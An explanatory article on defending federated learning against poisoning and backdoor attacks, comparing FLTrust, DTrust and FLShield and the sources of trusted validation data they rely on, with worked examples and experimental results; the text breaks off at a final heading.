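# Where a Federated Learning Server Can Get Clean Validation Data Without Collecting User Data

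## Why a federated server wants trusted data, and what the data must be like

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The phones or computers that hold the data are called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model to a central server, which combines the changes it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Typed messages and photos are useful for training, but people may not want a company to hold copies of them. Google has since used federated learning for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for its QuickType keyboard.

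In federated learning, the server's operator never sees the data behind an update, so anyone who controls a client can send a harmful update. Many defenses score each update against trusted data, a small set of examples that the operator believes to be clean. An operator who has promised not to collect user data has no obvious source for these examples.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. In federated learning, the server keeps the current version, the global model, and improves it in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a template that covers most systems. The server selects some of the available clients and sends them the global model. Each selected client trains it on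 local examples and returns a client update, which is the trained parameters minus the ones it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and starts the next round with a new selection of clients.

McMahan and colleagues proposed averaging client updates, weighted by the number of examples each client has. If client k has nₖ of the n examples in a round and sends the update gₖ, the global model w becomes w + Σ (nₖ/n) gₖ.

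In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues put a typical population at between a million and ten billion devices, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for each round. A phone might take part only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, and will probably take part only once in training a given model. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) puts their number at two to a hundred, with each one present throughout training.

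Suppose four phones hold equal amounts of data and send the updates 1, 2, 3 and 2 for a single parameter. The average is 2, so the parameter rises by 2. If an attacker controls the fourth phone and wants the parameter to fall by 2 instead, the attacker can send −14. The four updates then add up to −8, so the average is −2, even though the other three phones are honest.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that whenever a server combines updates by a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, one participant can make the result equal anything it likes. For a plain average, the attacker multiplies the desired result by the number of clients, subtracts everyone else's updates, and sends the result. Exact control therefore requires knowing the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker has this knowledge. An attacker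 who has to guess can still push the average a long way in the chosen direction by sending a very large update.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting a model through bad training data or bad updates. An attacker can tamper with the examples on a client and let training run as usual, or can skip the training and write the update directly. Some attackers want the model to fail. Others want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model classifies ordinary images correctly, but labels a green car "bird" when the attacker adds the mark. The trigger can also be something already in the image. For example, an attacker could make the model label every green car "bird".

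The threat is more pressing when there are few participants. One dishonest hospital among ten takes part in every round, whereas the server may never select one dishonest phone among a hundred million. Avent and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors. For an app on a million phones, 10% is 100,000 devices, which would be hard to control unless the attacker can register fake ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world and describes three documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None of these was a federated system, but all three kept learning from whatever strangers sent them, as a federated server does by design.

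### Why comparing clients with one another is not enough

An operator can try to do without trusted data by replacing the average with a rule that extreme values affect less. The median of 1, 2, 3 and −14 is 1.5, close to the honest result. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours. Such rules cope well with crude attacks, but they generally need an honest majority, and an attacker who knows the rule can craft updates that pass it. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) ran such a tailored attack against Krum on handwritten digit recognition. The model's error rate rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

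Honest clients also disagree with each other, because their data is usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Here, that means the clients' datasets follow different distributions. One person types mostly in Welsh and another mostly about football, so neither phone's data is representative of all users. In the small example, an honest update from the Welsh speaker's phone might be −1, while a careful attacker sends 0. The honest update looks worse if the server judges updates only by their distance from the others. The operator therefore needs an outside standard, which trusted data can provide.

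### Two uses of trusted data

The server can use trusted data to compute a reference update by training the current global model on it, as a client would. If the trusted data resembles the clients' data, honest updates should point in roughly the same direction as the reference, since they all lower the loss on similar examples. If the reference is 1.5, the updates 1, 2 and 3 have the same sign as the reference and −14 does not. A real model has many parameters, so each update is a long list of numbers, and the server measures the angle between it and the reference instead of comparing signs. FLTrust uses this method and calls its trusted data the root dataset.

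The other use of trusted data is to test each client's update. The server applies the update to a copy of the global model and checks the loss or accuracy. If one update lowers the loss from 0.90 to 0.85 and another raises it to 1.40, the server can drop the second. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) ranks updates by how far they lower the loss, with a penalty for large updates, and averages only the best-ranked ones. Its proof requires just one honest participant, and in its image-classification experiments the server scored updates from 20 workers on as few as four examples at a time. Any such test can miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one if no trusted example contains the trigger.

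### The conflict with the design

Zeno's proof also assumes that the server draws those few examples from the same distribution as the training data. When the participants' datasets differ, Xie and colleagues assume that the server has access to the entire training set. That is reasonable for volunteer computing, their example, in which a coordinator hands out portions of a dataset it already owns. A federated server has no such dataset, because federated learning is designed to keep the training data off the server.

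Avent and colleagues pointed out early that existing backdoor defenses require careful examination of the training data, a held-out set with a similar distribution, or full control of training, and that a federated server may have none of these. In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) argue that assuming the server has clean data is often impractical and conflicts with the fundamentals of federated learning. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) makes the same objection to auxiliary validation datasets. However, the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) still counts defenses that score clients on validation data among the main families.

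A server could use proxy data, meaning data from another source that stands in for the clients' data, but this is a poor substitute on the tasks federated learning was intended for. McMahan and colleagues recommended the method for tasks where training on real device data has a distinct advantage over training on proxy data. For example, people write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, and the photos on a phone are probably unlike typical photos on Flickr.

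Still, data too poor to train a good model might be good enough to expose a bad update. Judging an update takes far fewer examples than training a model, and the data may not have to match the clients' data closely. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) builds a defense on a small server dataset whose distribution need not be close to the clients'. Kabir and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against taking the data from clients. Against other sources, it is a warning about data quality, and how serious it is depends on the source.

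Keeping data on the device does not make it fully private. McMahan and colleagues point out that in some simple text models, an update can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Operators have two main tools against such leaks.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the client updates. In a toy version, two phones with updates 1 and 2 agree on a secret number, say 50. One adds it and sends 51, the other subtracts it and sends −48, and the server learns only that the total is 3. Real protocols must also handle phones that drop out halfway. Hiding the individual updates weakens security, because most defenses work by scoring them.

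Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. In NIST's guidelines, Near, Darais and colleagues describe the ideal as an analysis whose outcome is equally likely whether or not a given person contributes their data. In practice, the operator adds random noise so that one person's data can change the probability of any outcome only within a set bound. In the basic form, that bound is a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Adding more noise lowers ε but usually reduces accuracy.

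### Five tests for a source of trusted data

Trusted data must above all be clean, because corrupt data can make a defense favor the attacker. In the small example, if an attacker can move the reference update to −2, the malicious update of −14 agrees with it and the three honest updates do not. Judging whether the data is clean requires knowing who could have written or altered the examples. Filtering them afterwards is a weak substitute, since NIST finds data sanitisation less effective against stealthy poisoning.

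Whether honest updates pass depends on how closely the trusted data resembles the clients' data as a whole, including its less common parts. Kabir and colleagues doubt that any dataset a server collects can represent the full variety of clients. A poor match lets attackers through, and it also harms honest users. If the trusted text contains no Welsh, a Welsh speaker's honest updates may score badly round after round, and the model will go on serving that user poorly.

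A label is the right answer attached to an example. Labels must be correct because both uses of trusted data compare the model's answers with them. For next-word prediction, the text itself supplies the label, which is the word that came next. Labels for other tasks are harder to get. McMahan and colleagues give the example of predicting which photos a user will look at again or share, where the labels come from the user's own behaviour. An outsider could collect similar photos but would have no way to label them.

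The privacy risk of a data source depends on what it reveals about people, and to whom. A public dataset may reveal nothing new about the clients, while a sample of their messages exposes what federated learning was meant to protect. Other sources fall in between because the operator derives them from client data without copying it, such as a statistical model that clients train together. Their risk depends on how much of an individual's data remains in the result, and on whether differential privacy limits that amount.

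The last requirement is that the scheme work with millions of devices that come and go. In the cross-device setting, the server cannot contact a particular phone, and Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the selected devices to fail or drop out during a round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that the server reaches clients only through a sampling process it has limited control over. A scheme that needs the same clients every round, or a long record of each client's conduct, may work for ten hospitals but not for a phone keyboard. The server's workload must also be manageable, since measuring the loss for 1,000 updates a round over 1,000 rounds means testing a million models.

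## Data written and labelled by the operator's staff: FLTrust

An operator can have its own staff write or label the trusted data instead of taking it from users. Cao and colleagues proposed this for FLTrust. For digit recognition, they suggest hiring people to label some handwritten digits. For next-word prediction, they write that Google enlists employees to type with Gboard to create the root dataset, and cite a 2017 Google blog post. They argue that an operator can often collect the data by hand because FLTrust needs only about 100 examples.

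Users lose no privacy with this source, and it works with millions of devices because clients do nothing extra. The operator also knows who wrote the examples, although Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an insider could poison them and that FLTrust might then fail. The main doubt is whether a hundred examples written by employees can resemble all the clients' data.

### From root dataset to trust score

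FLTrust turns the angle between each client update gᵢ and the reference update g₀ into a trust score, which is the cosine of that angle, with negative values replaced by zero. The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart. The server rescales every client update to the length of g₀ and averages the results, using the trust scores TSᵢ as weights:

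g = Σ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference update is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest client sends (4, 3) and an attacker sends (50, 0). Their trust scores are 0.96 and 0.6. Rescaling both updates to length 5 leaves the honest one unchanged and shrinks the attacker's to (5, 0), so the average weighted by trust score is about (4.4, 1.8). A plain average of the original updates would be (27, 1.5). The attacker still has some influence but can't increase it by sending a larger update.

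FLTrust does not include the reference update in the average. Cao and colleagues tried including it with a trust score of 1, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The error rate was 0.07 without an attack but 0.94 under an attack designed against FLTrust. Normal FLTrust had an error rate of 0.06 under its own tailored attack. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 0.21. They attribute both the 0.94 and the 0.21 to the small size of the root dataset.

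### Where the experiments got their data

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with data taken from their simulated clients rather than written by staff. They pooled the clients' clean training data, drew 100 examples at random and removed those examples from the clients' data. A real operator cannot do this, and it guarantees that the sample closely matches the clients' data. With 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate under attacks meant to ruin the model was at most 0.04 above that of plain averaging with no attack. The experiments measure how well the defense works once an operator has a representative sample, and they did not test whether staff could write one.

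Cao and colleagues also varied the size of the root dataset on MNIST from 50 to 500 examples. A hundred examples were enough to stop the attacks, and larger sets reduced the error only slightly.

### What a small set can measure

A hundred examples measure accuracy only roughly. If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n random examples has a standard error, or typical gap from the true value, of √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% accuracy, 100 examples give a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 84% to 96%. With 10 examples in each of ten classes, the standard error for a single class is about 9.5 points, so an attack that lowers accuracy on the digit 7 from 90% to 80% would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Reducing the standard error for one class to 1 point takes 900 examples of that class.

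Testing the model before and after an update on the same examples reduces the noise, because only the answers that change affect the measured difference in accuracy. If 6 of 100 answers change, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 percentage points. An update that lowers accuracy by half a point would still go unnoticed, and an attacker can send one every round.

FLTrust compares the directions of updates instead of accuracies, but the direction of the reference update also depends on which examples the root dataset happens to contain. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can push the model from the best possible one. One factor in this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the root dataset's size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The proof assumes the examples come from the same distribution as the clients' data.

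A root dataset can be too small, even though the reference update only has to point in roughly the right direction. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) divided simulated clients into ten groups and gave each group its own root dataset. Without an attack, the model reached 96% accuracy on MNIST with 100 examples per group. With 10, it learned more slowly and reached only 79%.

### When one class dominates

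Cao and colleagues also tested unrepresentative root datasets. They drew a chosen share of the 100 examples from one class and spread the rest over the other classes. The table shows FLTrust's error rate under the attack designed against it.

| Task | Balanced set | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST, non-IID clients) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Clothing photos (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
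| Photos of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Physical activity from phone sensors (HAR) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Tissue images (CH-MNIST) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

FLTrust tolerates a moderate class imbalance in the operator's data but fails abruptly as the imbalance grows. If one of ten classes makes up 40% of the examples, about seven examples remain for each of the other nine classes. At 80%, about two remain. An operator might not notice the problem before an attack, because the 80% set gave an error rate of only 0.11 on MNIST when all clients were honest.

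Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, repeated the test on a task with many more classes. Their paper is mainly about an attack in which each malicious client works alone, without knowing the server's defense or seeing other clients' updates. They used the Purchase dataset, which describes customers by 600 yes-or-no features of their shopping and sorts them into 100 classes. The root dataset again had 100 examples, and 20% of the clients were malicious. The last column below gives the accuracy under attack, which is the accuracy without the attack minus the accuracy lost to it.

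| Share of root dataset from one class | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy lost to attack (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91 | 8.83 | 65.08 |
| 0.3 | 71.52 | 9.95 | 61.57 |
| 0.5 | 68.50 | 10.25 | 58.25 |
| 0.7 | 61.90 | 14.82 | 47.08 |
| 0.9 | 60.22 | 17.11 | 43.11 |

A skewed set does harm here even when nobody attacks. If 10 of the 100 examples come from one class, the other 99 classes share 90 examples, so at least nine classes have none. The decline is more gradual than in the tests by Cao and colleagues, but the conditions were also easier, since the clients' datasets all followed the same distribution and the attack was not designed against FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues still found FLTrust the most consistent of the defenses they tested, and they recommend it wherever an operator can collect a small trusted set.

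### What staff can imitate

Class balance is the easiest property for an operator to control. The operator can ask employees to write ten of each digit, and the labels are correct because the writers know which digit they meant. The same approach works for photos of common objects and for the activity task in the first table, since an employee can carry a phone while walking, sitting or climbing stairs.

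Reproducing the variety within each class is harder. Some people write a 7 with a bar through it and others do not, but the staff of one office may all write it the same way. The operator can fix this for digits by asking a few more people. Private typing is harder to imitate, because employees who know that their employer will keep the text are unlikely to write as they would to a partner or a doctor. The staff may also include no one who speaks a particular rare dialect, and their colleagues cannot convincingly imitate it.

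The operator's staff cannot produce medical records themselves. The tissue images in the first table came from patients with colorectal cancer, and a doctor employed by the operator could only label such images. In a federation of hospitals, federated learning is meant to keep patients' records at the hospitals.

Neither Cao and colleagues nor Mouri and colleagues tested examples that people had written for the purpose. Their skewed sets had the wrong mix of classes, but each example was real and came from the same benchmark. Text written by employees could have the right mix of topics and still differ from users' messages in every sentence.

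### The objection that a representative set is impractical

Later papers also make this objection. *Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kumar, Mohan and Machiry, 2024) argues that it is hard to collect a reliable root dataset with the clients' overall distribution. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) adds that when clients differ greatly, even a representative sample of all clients' data is far from each client's data, so FLTrust often misjudges honest clients. Rassou and Gonzalez give the example of a keyboard for English speakers in the United States, where people in Wisconsin may talk much like each other but differently from people in Alabama.

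Kabir and colleagues object that a root dataset conflicts with the design of federated learning, and Mouri and colleagues agree. This objection is weak when employees write the data. The critics also used convenient samples themselves. When Gangwal and colleagues compared their defense with FLTrust, they drew FLTrust's root dataset from the clients' clean data, with equal numbers from each class.

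Cao and colleagues argue that an operator can make a clean set cheaply because the set is small. This addresses the cost of the data but not its variety, since paying employees to type another thousand messages does not help a Welsh speaker if none of them writes Welsh.

Rassou and Gonzalez propose a separate root dataset for each group of similar clients, such as the users in one state. An intermediate server runs FLTrust within the group, and a central server combines the groups' results. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy by more than 50% over FLTrust under two strong attacks. However, they formed the groups using the clients' class mix, which a real server would not know. They also could not reproduce the high CIFAR-10 accuracy that Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust, so their comparison may overstate the new method's advantage.

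Their test on wildlife photos is closer to a real deployment, because the differences between clients came from cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. One attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 0.64 to 0.43, while the version with a root dataset for each region fell only from 0.65 to 0.60. Plain averaging did better than both, with and without an attack. The training runs were short, but the result suggests a poorly matched root dataset can do more harm than the attackers.

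Separate sets also multiply the work. A hundred examples for each of 50 states comes to 5,000. A large company could pay for that many, but it would also need to know which groups matter and find writers in each one.

### Keeping data from an earlier training stage

Some operators already have suitable data. A company may first train a model centrally on data it is entitled to hold, then use federated learning to adapt the model to data on users' devices. It can keep part of the original training data as a root dataset. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this in a tutorial for a summer school on federated learning.

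Perifanis and Pavlidis first trained an image model centrally on 40,000 sketches from Quick, Draw!, a public collection of doodles by players of an online game. The model learned to recognise ten classes, including circles, stars and donuts, with 97.5% accuracy. Ten simulated clients then continued the training for 50 rounds, changing only the model's last layer. The clients used sketches from the same collection, chosen because they were difficult for the model. The server kept 1,000 of the original sketches, 100 from each class, and used them as FLTrust's root dataset.

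The malicious clients planted a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to the corner of some training sketches and labelling them "donut". The table shows how often the final model classified other sketches as donuts when they had the pattern.

| Malicious clients | Plain averaging (%) | FLTrust with retained data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 21.87 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 31.27 | 4.02 |
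| 100% | 54.71 | 50.20 |

FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy on ordinary sketches. In an attack where 30% of the clients labelled their circles as donuts, it cut the share of circles that the model misclassified as donuts from 12.6% to 0.8%. It added about 6% to computing time.

The poisoned updates agreed less with the reference than honest ones did, even though no sketch in the root dataset carried the pattern. Honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43, compared with 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones. FLTrust never excluded a client completely. When half the clients were malicious, it reduced their share of the total weight from 50% to 27%, and rescaling limited the size of their updates. The backdoor was still growing slowly when training ended, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50.

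Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, and their attackers did not adapt to the defense. They also took the retained sketches from the same distribution as the test sketches, which they note favours FLTrust.

The operator can use retained data only if it trained on the same task before the federated stage and is still allowed to keep the data. Data from general pre-training is not enough. The model in this study was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, which could not have served as labelled sketches. Retained data is also only as clean as its original source, which in this case was a game open to anyone. Like other proxy data, it is likely to match the clients' data worst on the tasks that gain most from federated learning.

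## Samples from volunteers, shared or kept on the device: DTrust and FLShield

An operator whose staff cannot write realistic examples can ask users for real ones. If one user in a hundred agrees to upload a message or photo, an app with a million users gets 10,000 examples, far more than the hundred or so that FLTrust needs. These examples come from the same phones as the training data, but the operator then holds user data and cannot easily tell honest volunteers from attackers. Some newer defenses avoid the upload by having clients test models on their own data and report only the results.

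### Sharing data to help clients agree

Researchers first proposed shared data as a remedy for non-IID client data, without considering attackers. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients so that each held a single class. The clients' updates pulled the model in different directions, and accuracy fell by up to 51 percentage points. To counter this, the server gives every client some examples from a common dataset with equal numbers of each class. With 5% shared data, accuracy rose by about 30%.

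In this scheme, the server sends the shared data to the clients, so it must already have that data. Like a root dataset, the shared data is hard to make representative, as the survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) points out. *FedFMC* (2020) notes that legal and social barriers often prevent anyone from sharing representative data, and that a shared set may make poisoning easier. According to *LoAdaBoost* (2018), sharing more data improves accuracy but makes the training less decentralised.

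Volunteers could supply the data. *Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (Yoshida, Nishio and colleagues, 2019) assumes that fewer than 1% of clients let the server upload their data, perhaps in return for money or a free subscription. In each round, randomly selected clients report how many examples of each class they hold, how fast their connection is and whether they permit uploads. The server collects roughly equal numbers of examples from each class, trains a model on them and averages it with the other clients' models. In a simulated mobile network with 1,000 clients, this gave 13.5% higher accuracy on non-IID data than earlier schemes.

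Yoshida and colleagues remark that a large enough reward would make federated learning unnecessary, because the server could train on the volunteers' data alone. A defense needs far less data, but the server must choose the volunteers more carefully. For each class, Hybrid-FL takes data first from the volunteer with the fastest connection, and it relies on what clients report about their own data. An attacker with a fast connection who claims to hold a rare class would be among the first chosen.

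### DTrust: uploading only after an alarm

*CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2022) uses shared samples to defend against attackers. In this cross-silo system, organisations jointly train a model to detect malware in their web traffic. Infected computers often contact the attacker's server over HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, and the model classifies each logged request as malicious or benign. In CELEST's defense, DTrust, each organisation keeps a small trust dataset, such as logged requests to a known malware server, and sends it to the CELEST server only if the global model becomes markedly worse on it.

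When a client receives a new global model, it measures the loss L on its trust dataset and compares it with the lowest loss in any earlier round, Lₘᵢₙ. The loss impact is (L − Lₘᵢₙ)/Lₘᵢₙ. If Lₘᵢₙ is 0.20 and L is 0.30, the loss impact is 50%. If the loss impact exceeds a set threshold, the client sends the server its trust dataset and the number of the round with the best model.

The server first uses VirusTotal or a similar service to confirm that the dataset contains real malicious traffic. It then checks that the earlier model does well on the dataset and the current one does not. To find the client responsible, it recomputes the current model without each client's update in turn and measures the loss each time. If the loss drops from 0.30 to 0.21 without a certain client, that client's loss impact is 0.09/0.21, or about 43%. The server removes clients whose impact exceeds a threshold,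 undoes their updates and contacts them, since an outsider may have compromised them.

Ongun and colleagues tested DTrust on 30 simulated clients built from the traffic of two universities. Five malicious clients labelled one kind of attack traffic as benign and enlarged their updates. Five "helper" clients had seen the same traffic before and labelled it correctly. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more malicious requests with fewer false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

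| Traffic the attackers wanted to hide | Clean training | Poisoned, no defense | Poisoned, DTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Attack on ThinkPHP, a web framework | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

DTrust detected the poisoning in fewer than four rounds of 30 minutes each. Limiting the size of updates, a common and simpler defense, left the score in the first row at 0.11.

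A client flags an attack only if its trust dataset contains the kind of traffic the attackers want to hide. Ongun and colleagues argue that many separate trust datasets cover more kinds of attack than one central set could. Helpers also make the model itself harder to ruin. Without a defense, one attacker could ruin it when there was one helper, but it took five attackers when there were five helpers. Leaving out one client at a time has a weakness in principle, because if several attackers send similar updates, removing one leaves the others' updates in place.

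### Labels that an outsider can check

DTrust can accept data from clients it does not trust because outsiders can verify the labels. A server that controls malware is malicious no matter who reports it, and security companies may already have a record of it. No comparable service can confirm that a message is typical of a keyboard's users. Ongun and colleagues note that tools for checking labels may not exist for image classification or activity recognition.

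The check has gaps even for malware. When the team ran CELEST at the two universities, they looked up 66 highly ranked requests that neither their staged attacks nor the existing detection system accounted for. VirusTotal confirmed 42 as malicious, and the other 24 remained unknown. VirusTotal might likewise be unable to confirm a trust dataset of very new malware. It is also one of NIST's three documented cases of poisoning, so an attacker might corrupt the reference as well as the model.

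DTrust's setting also helps because the clients are organisations with security staff, and a trust dataset can consist largely of traffic to malware servers, which is less sensitive than what employees or students read online. But the server needs to see each client's update. With secure aggregation, DTrust could return to an earlier global model but could not identify which client had damaged the current one.

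### What a volunteer gives up

A volunteer who provides validation data for a phone keyboard gives the operator text that federated learning would have kept on the phone. The operator can limit the loss of privacy by taking one message from each of a hundred people and showing each volunteer the message before uploading it. Apple also relies on users who opt in, but their messages stay on their devices.

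Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. They can then have their data deleted unless the operator has another legal ground for keeping it, but the withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Deleting one test message from a hundred is simple, but the operator can find the right one only if it has recorded who sent each message, and that record is itself a privacy risk.

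Removing a message's influence on the model is harder. In Hybrid-FL, the server trains on the uploads and averages the result into the global model, so the model may retain traces of them. In FLTrust, by contrast, an example in the root dataset affects the model only indirectly.

A volunteer also cannot consent for other people. A conversation includes someone else's messages, and a volunteer's own message may mention a friend's illness. Photos show relatives, strangers and children. The operator can accept only text the volunteer wrote and ask for messages that mention nobody else, but the sample will then look less like ordinary conversation.

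Volunteers probably differ from other users too. People whose messages are sensitive have more reason to refuse, and payment attracts people who need the money. Suppose 1% of users write in Welsh. A random sample of 100 users has a 37% chance of including no Welsh speaker (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If Welsh speakers volunteer half as often as everyone else, they make up about 0.5% of volunteers, and the chance that a sample of 100 volunteers includes none rises to 60%. An operator that knows about the gap can recruit more Welsh speakers, but it can do little about differences it does not measure, such as how willing people are to share a message about their health.

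### How many volunteers are attackers

The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If 1% of volunteers are attackers, the probability that 100 randomly chosen volunteers include at least one attacker is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The share may be higher than 1% even when attackers are rare among users, because attackers have more reason than others to volunteer.

An app might have a million users, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) are attackers. If all the attackers volunteer but only 1% of the honest users do (9,990 people), attackers make up about 9% of the 10,990 volunteers. A sample of 100 volunteers would contain about nine attackers on average and would almost certainly contain at least one.

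If a fraction a of users are attackers who all volunteer, and a fraction h of honest users volunteer, the attackers' share of volunteers is a / (a + (1 − a)h). Collecting more examples does not change this share. Inviting a random selection of users does not change it either, because the attackers among them still accept more often. Persuading more honest users to volunteer reduces it. If 0.1% of users are attackers, raising the fraction of honest users who volunteer from 1% to 10% reduces the attackers' share from 9% to 1%. A reward might persuade more honest users, but it also gives people a reason to register fake accounts.

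The operator could accept only one example per person and exclude new accounts. It could also have staff read every example, which would further reduce privacy. Staff would catch crude poisoning, such as a photo with the wrong label, but a message written to mislead a keyboard model can look normal.

### FLShield: clients as validators

Volunteers don't have to upload their data if they can test models on their own devices. FLShield, the defense by Kabir and colleagues, uses randomly chosen clients as validators. Attackers can be overrepresented among volunteers, but random selection removes that advantage. If they control 0.1% of clients, they should make up about 0.1% of validators. The advantage returns if the operator lets users choose whether to validate.

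If the server sent validators an individual client's model, a malicious validator could use it to reconstruct that client's training data. Sending only the average of all updates would be safer, but one attacker could spoil the average in every round and force the server to reject it. FLShield therefore sends blends of several clients' updates, which Kabir and colleagues call representative models.

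After the clients send their updates, the server builds the representative models in one of two ways. For large systems, it groups similar updates into clusters and averages each cluster. For smaller systems, it makes one blend per client, with 25% from that client's update and 75% from the others. Among the others, updates that point in a similar direction to the client's get more weight, and opposing ones get no weight.

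The server sends each representative model to several validators, along with the previous global model. Each validator compares the two models on 10 to 30 examples per class that it did not use for training. For each class, it reports how much the representative model lowers the loss. If it has too few examples of a class, it leaves that entry blank and the server estimates it.

Next, the server discards reports that look unlike the others and averages the rest. It scores each representative model by its result on its worst class and keeps the better-scoring half. It then limits the size of the original updates that went into those models and averages them into the new global model.

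Scoring by the worst class exposes attacks on a single class. Suppose an honest model lowers the loss by 0.02 on each of ten classes, while a poisoned one lowers it by 0.06 on nine classes and raises it by 0.30 on the tenth. The poisoned model has the better average improvement, 0.024 against 0.020, but its worst-class score is −0.30, against 0.02 for the honest model.

Reporting results separately for each class also helps honest validators agree when their data differs. Kabir and colleagues tested this with clients who each had half of their examples in one class. The average distance between reports was 0.0128 for validators with different main classes and 0.0126 for validators with the same one. The server can therefore treat a report that differs sharply from the rest as suspicious.

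### Lying validators and results

Malicious validators can give good reports on poisoned models and bad reports on clean ones. Kabir and colleagues designed two attacks of this kind, in which the malicious validators knew how FLShield works and could estimate the honest reports. In one test on CIFAR-10, attackers tried to make the model mistake cars for trucks. Without the filter for unusual reports, the server caught only 10% of the poisoned updates, and the final model recognised 16% of cars. With the filter, the server caught all the poisoned updates, and the model recognised 83% of cars. The most successful attack by lying validators reduced detection of backdoored updates from 100% to 90%, but the backdoor still worked only 2.5% of the time.

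The next table shows how often the attackers succeeded when they controlled 40% of clients and did not lie as validators. The last column is for an ideal server that removes every poisoned update. Kabir and colleagues used their own implementation of FLTrust.

| Attack | Plain averaging (%) | FLTrust (%) | FLShield, clusters (%) | FLShield, one blend per client (%) | Ideal server (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
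| Coats mistaken for shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | 35.97 | 20.95 | 5.43 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Cars mistaken for trucks (CIFAR-10) | 42.08 | 35.26 | 5.27 | 6.14 | 4.46 |
| Good loans mistaken for written-off ones (loan records) | 52.13 | 7.22 | 2.56 | 2.22 | 3.98 |
| Backdoor (Fashion-MNIST) | 56.15 | 6.50 | 3.25 | 5.13 | 3.03 |
| Backdoor (CIFAR-10) | 66.27 | 20.15 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 2.75 |

FLShield came close to the ideal server in all five tests. The loan records are the most realistic case, because the 51 clients correspond to parts of the United States and differ naturally. A backdoor attack on those records weakened the version with one blend per client, but the cluster version resisted it.

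FLShield stopped these backdoors even though honest validators had no examples with the trigger. When an attacker trains more on triggered images and less on ordinary ones, the update lowers the loss on ordinary images by less than an honest update would. Kabir and colleagues found that attackers could pass the test by using very few triggered images, but with four in a batch of 64, the backdoor worked only 3% of the time, even under plain averaging. The test had to measure loss, because a version that compared accuracies could not distinguish backdoored models from honest ones.

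The server discards half of the representative models in every round, even without an attack. Overall accuracy stayed close to the ideal server's in the tests, but the discarding could still regularly put clients with unusual data at a disadvantage. FLShield also works only for classification, and Kabir and colleagues expect text generation to be difficult. For example, if a phone keyboard treats every possible next word as a class, few users will have ten examples of most classes.

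### The cost in bandwidth and exposure

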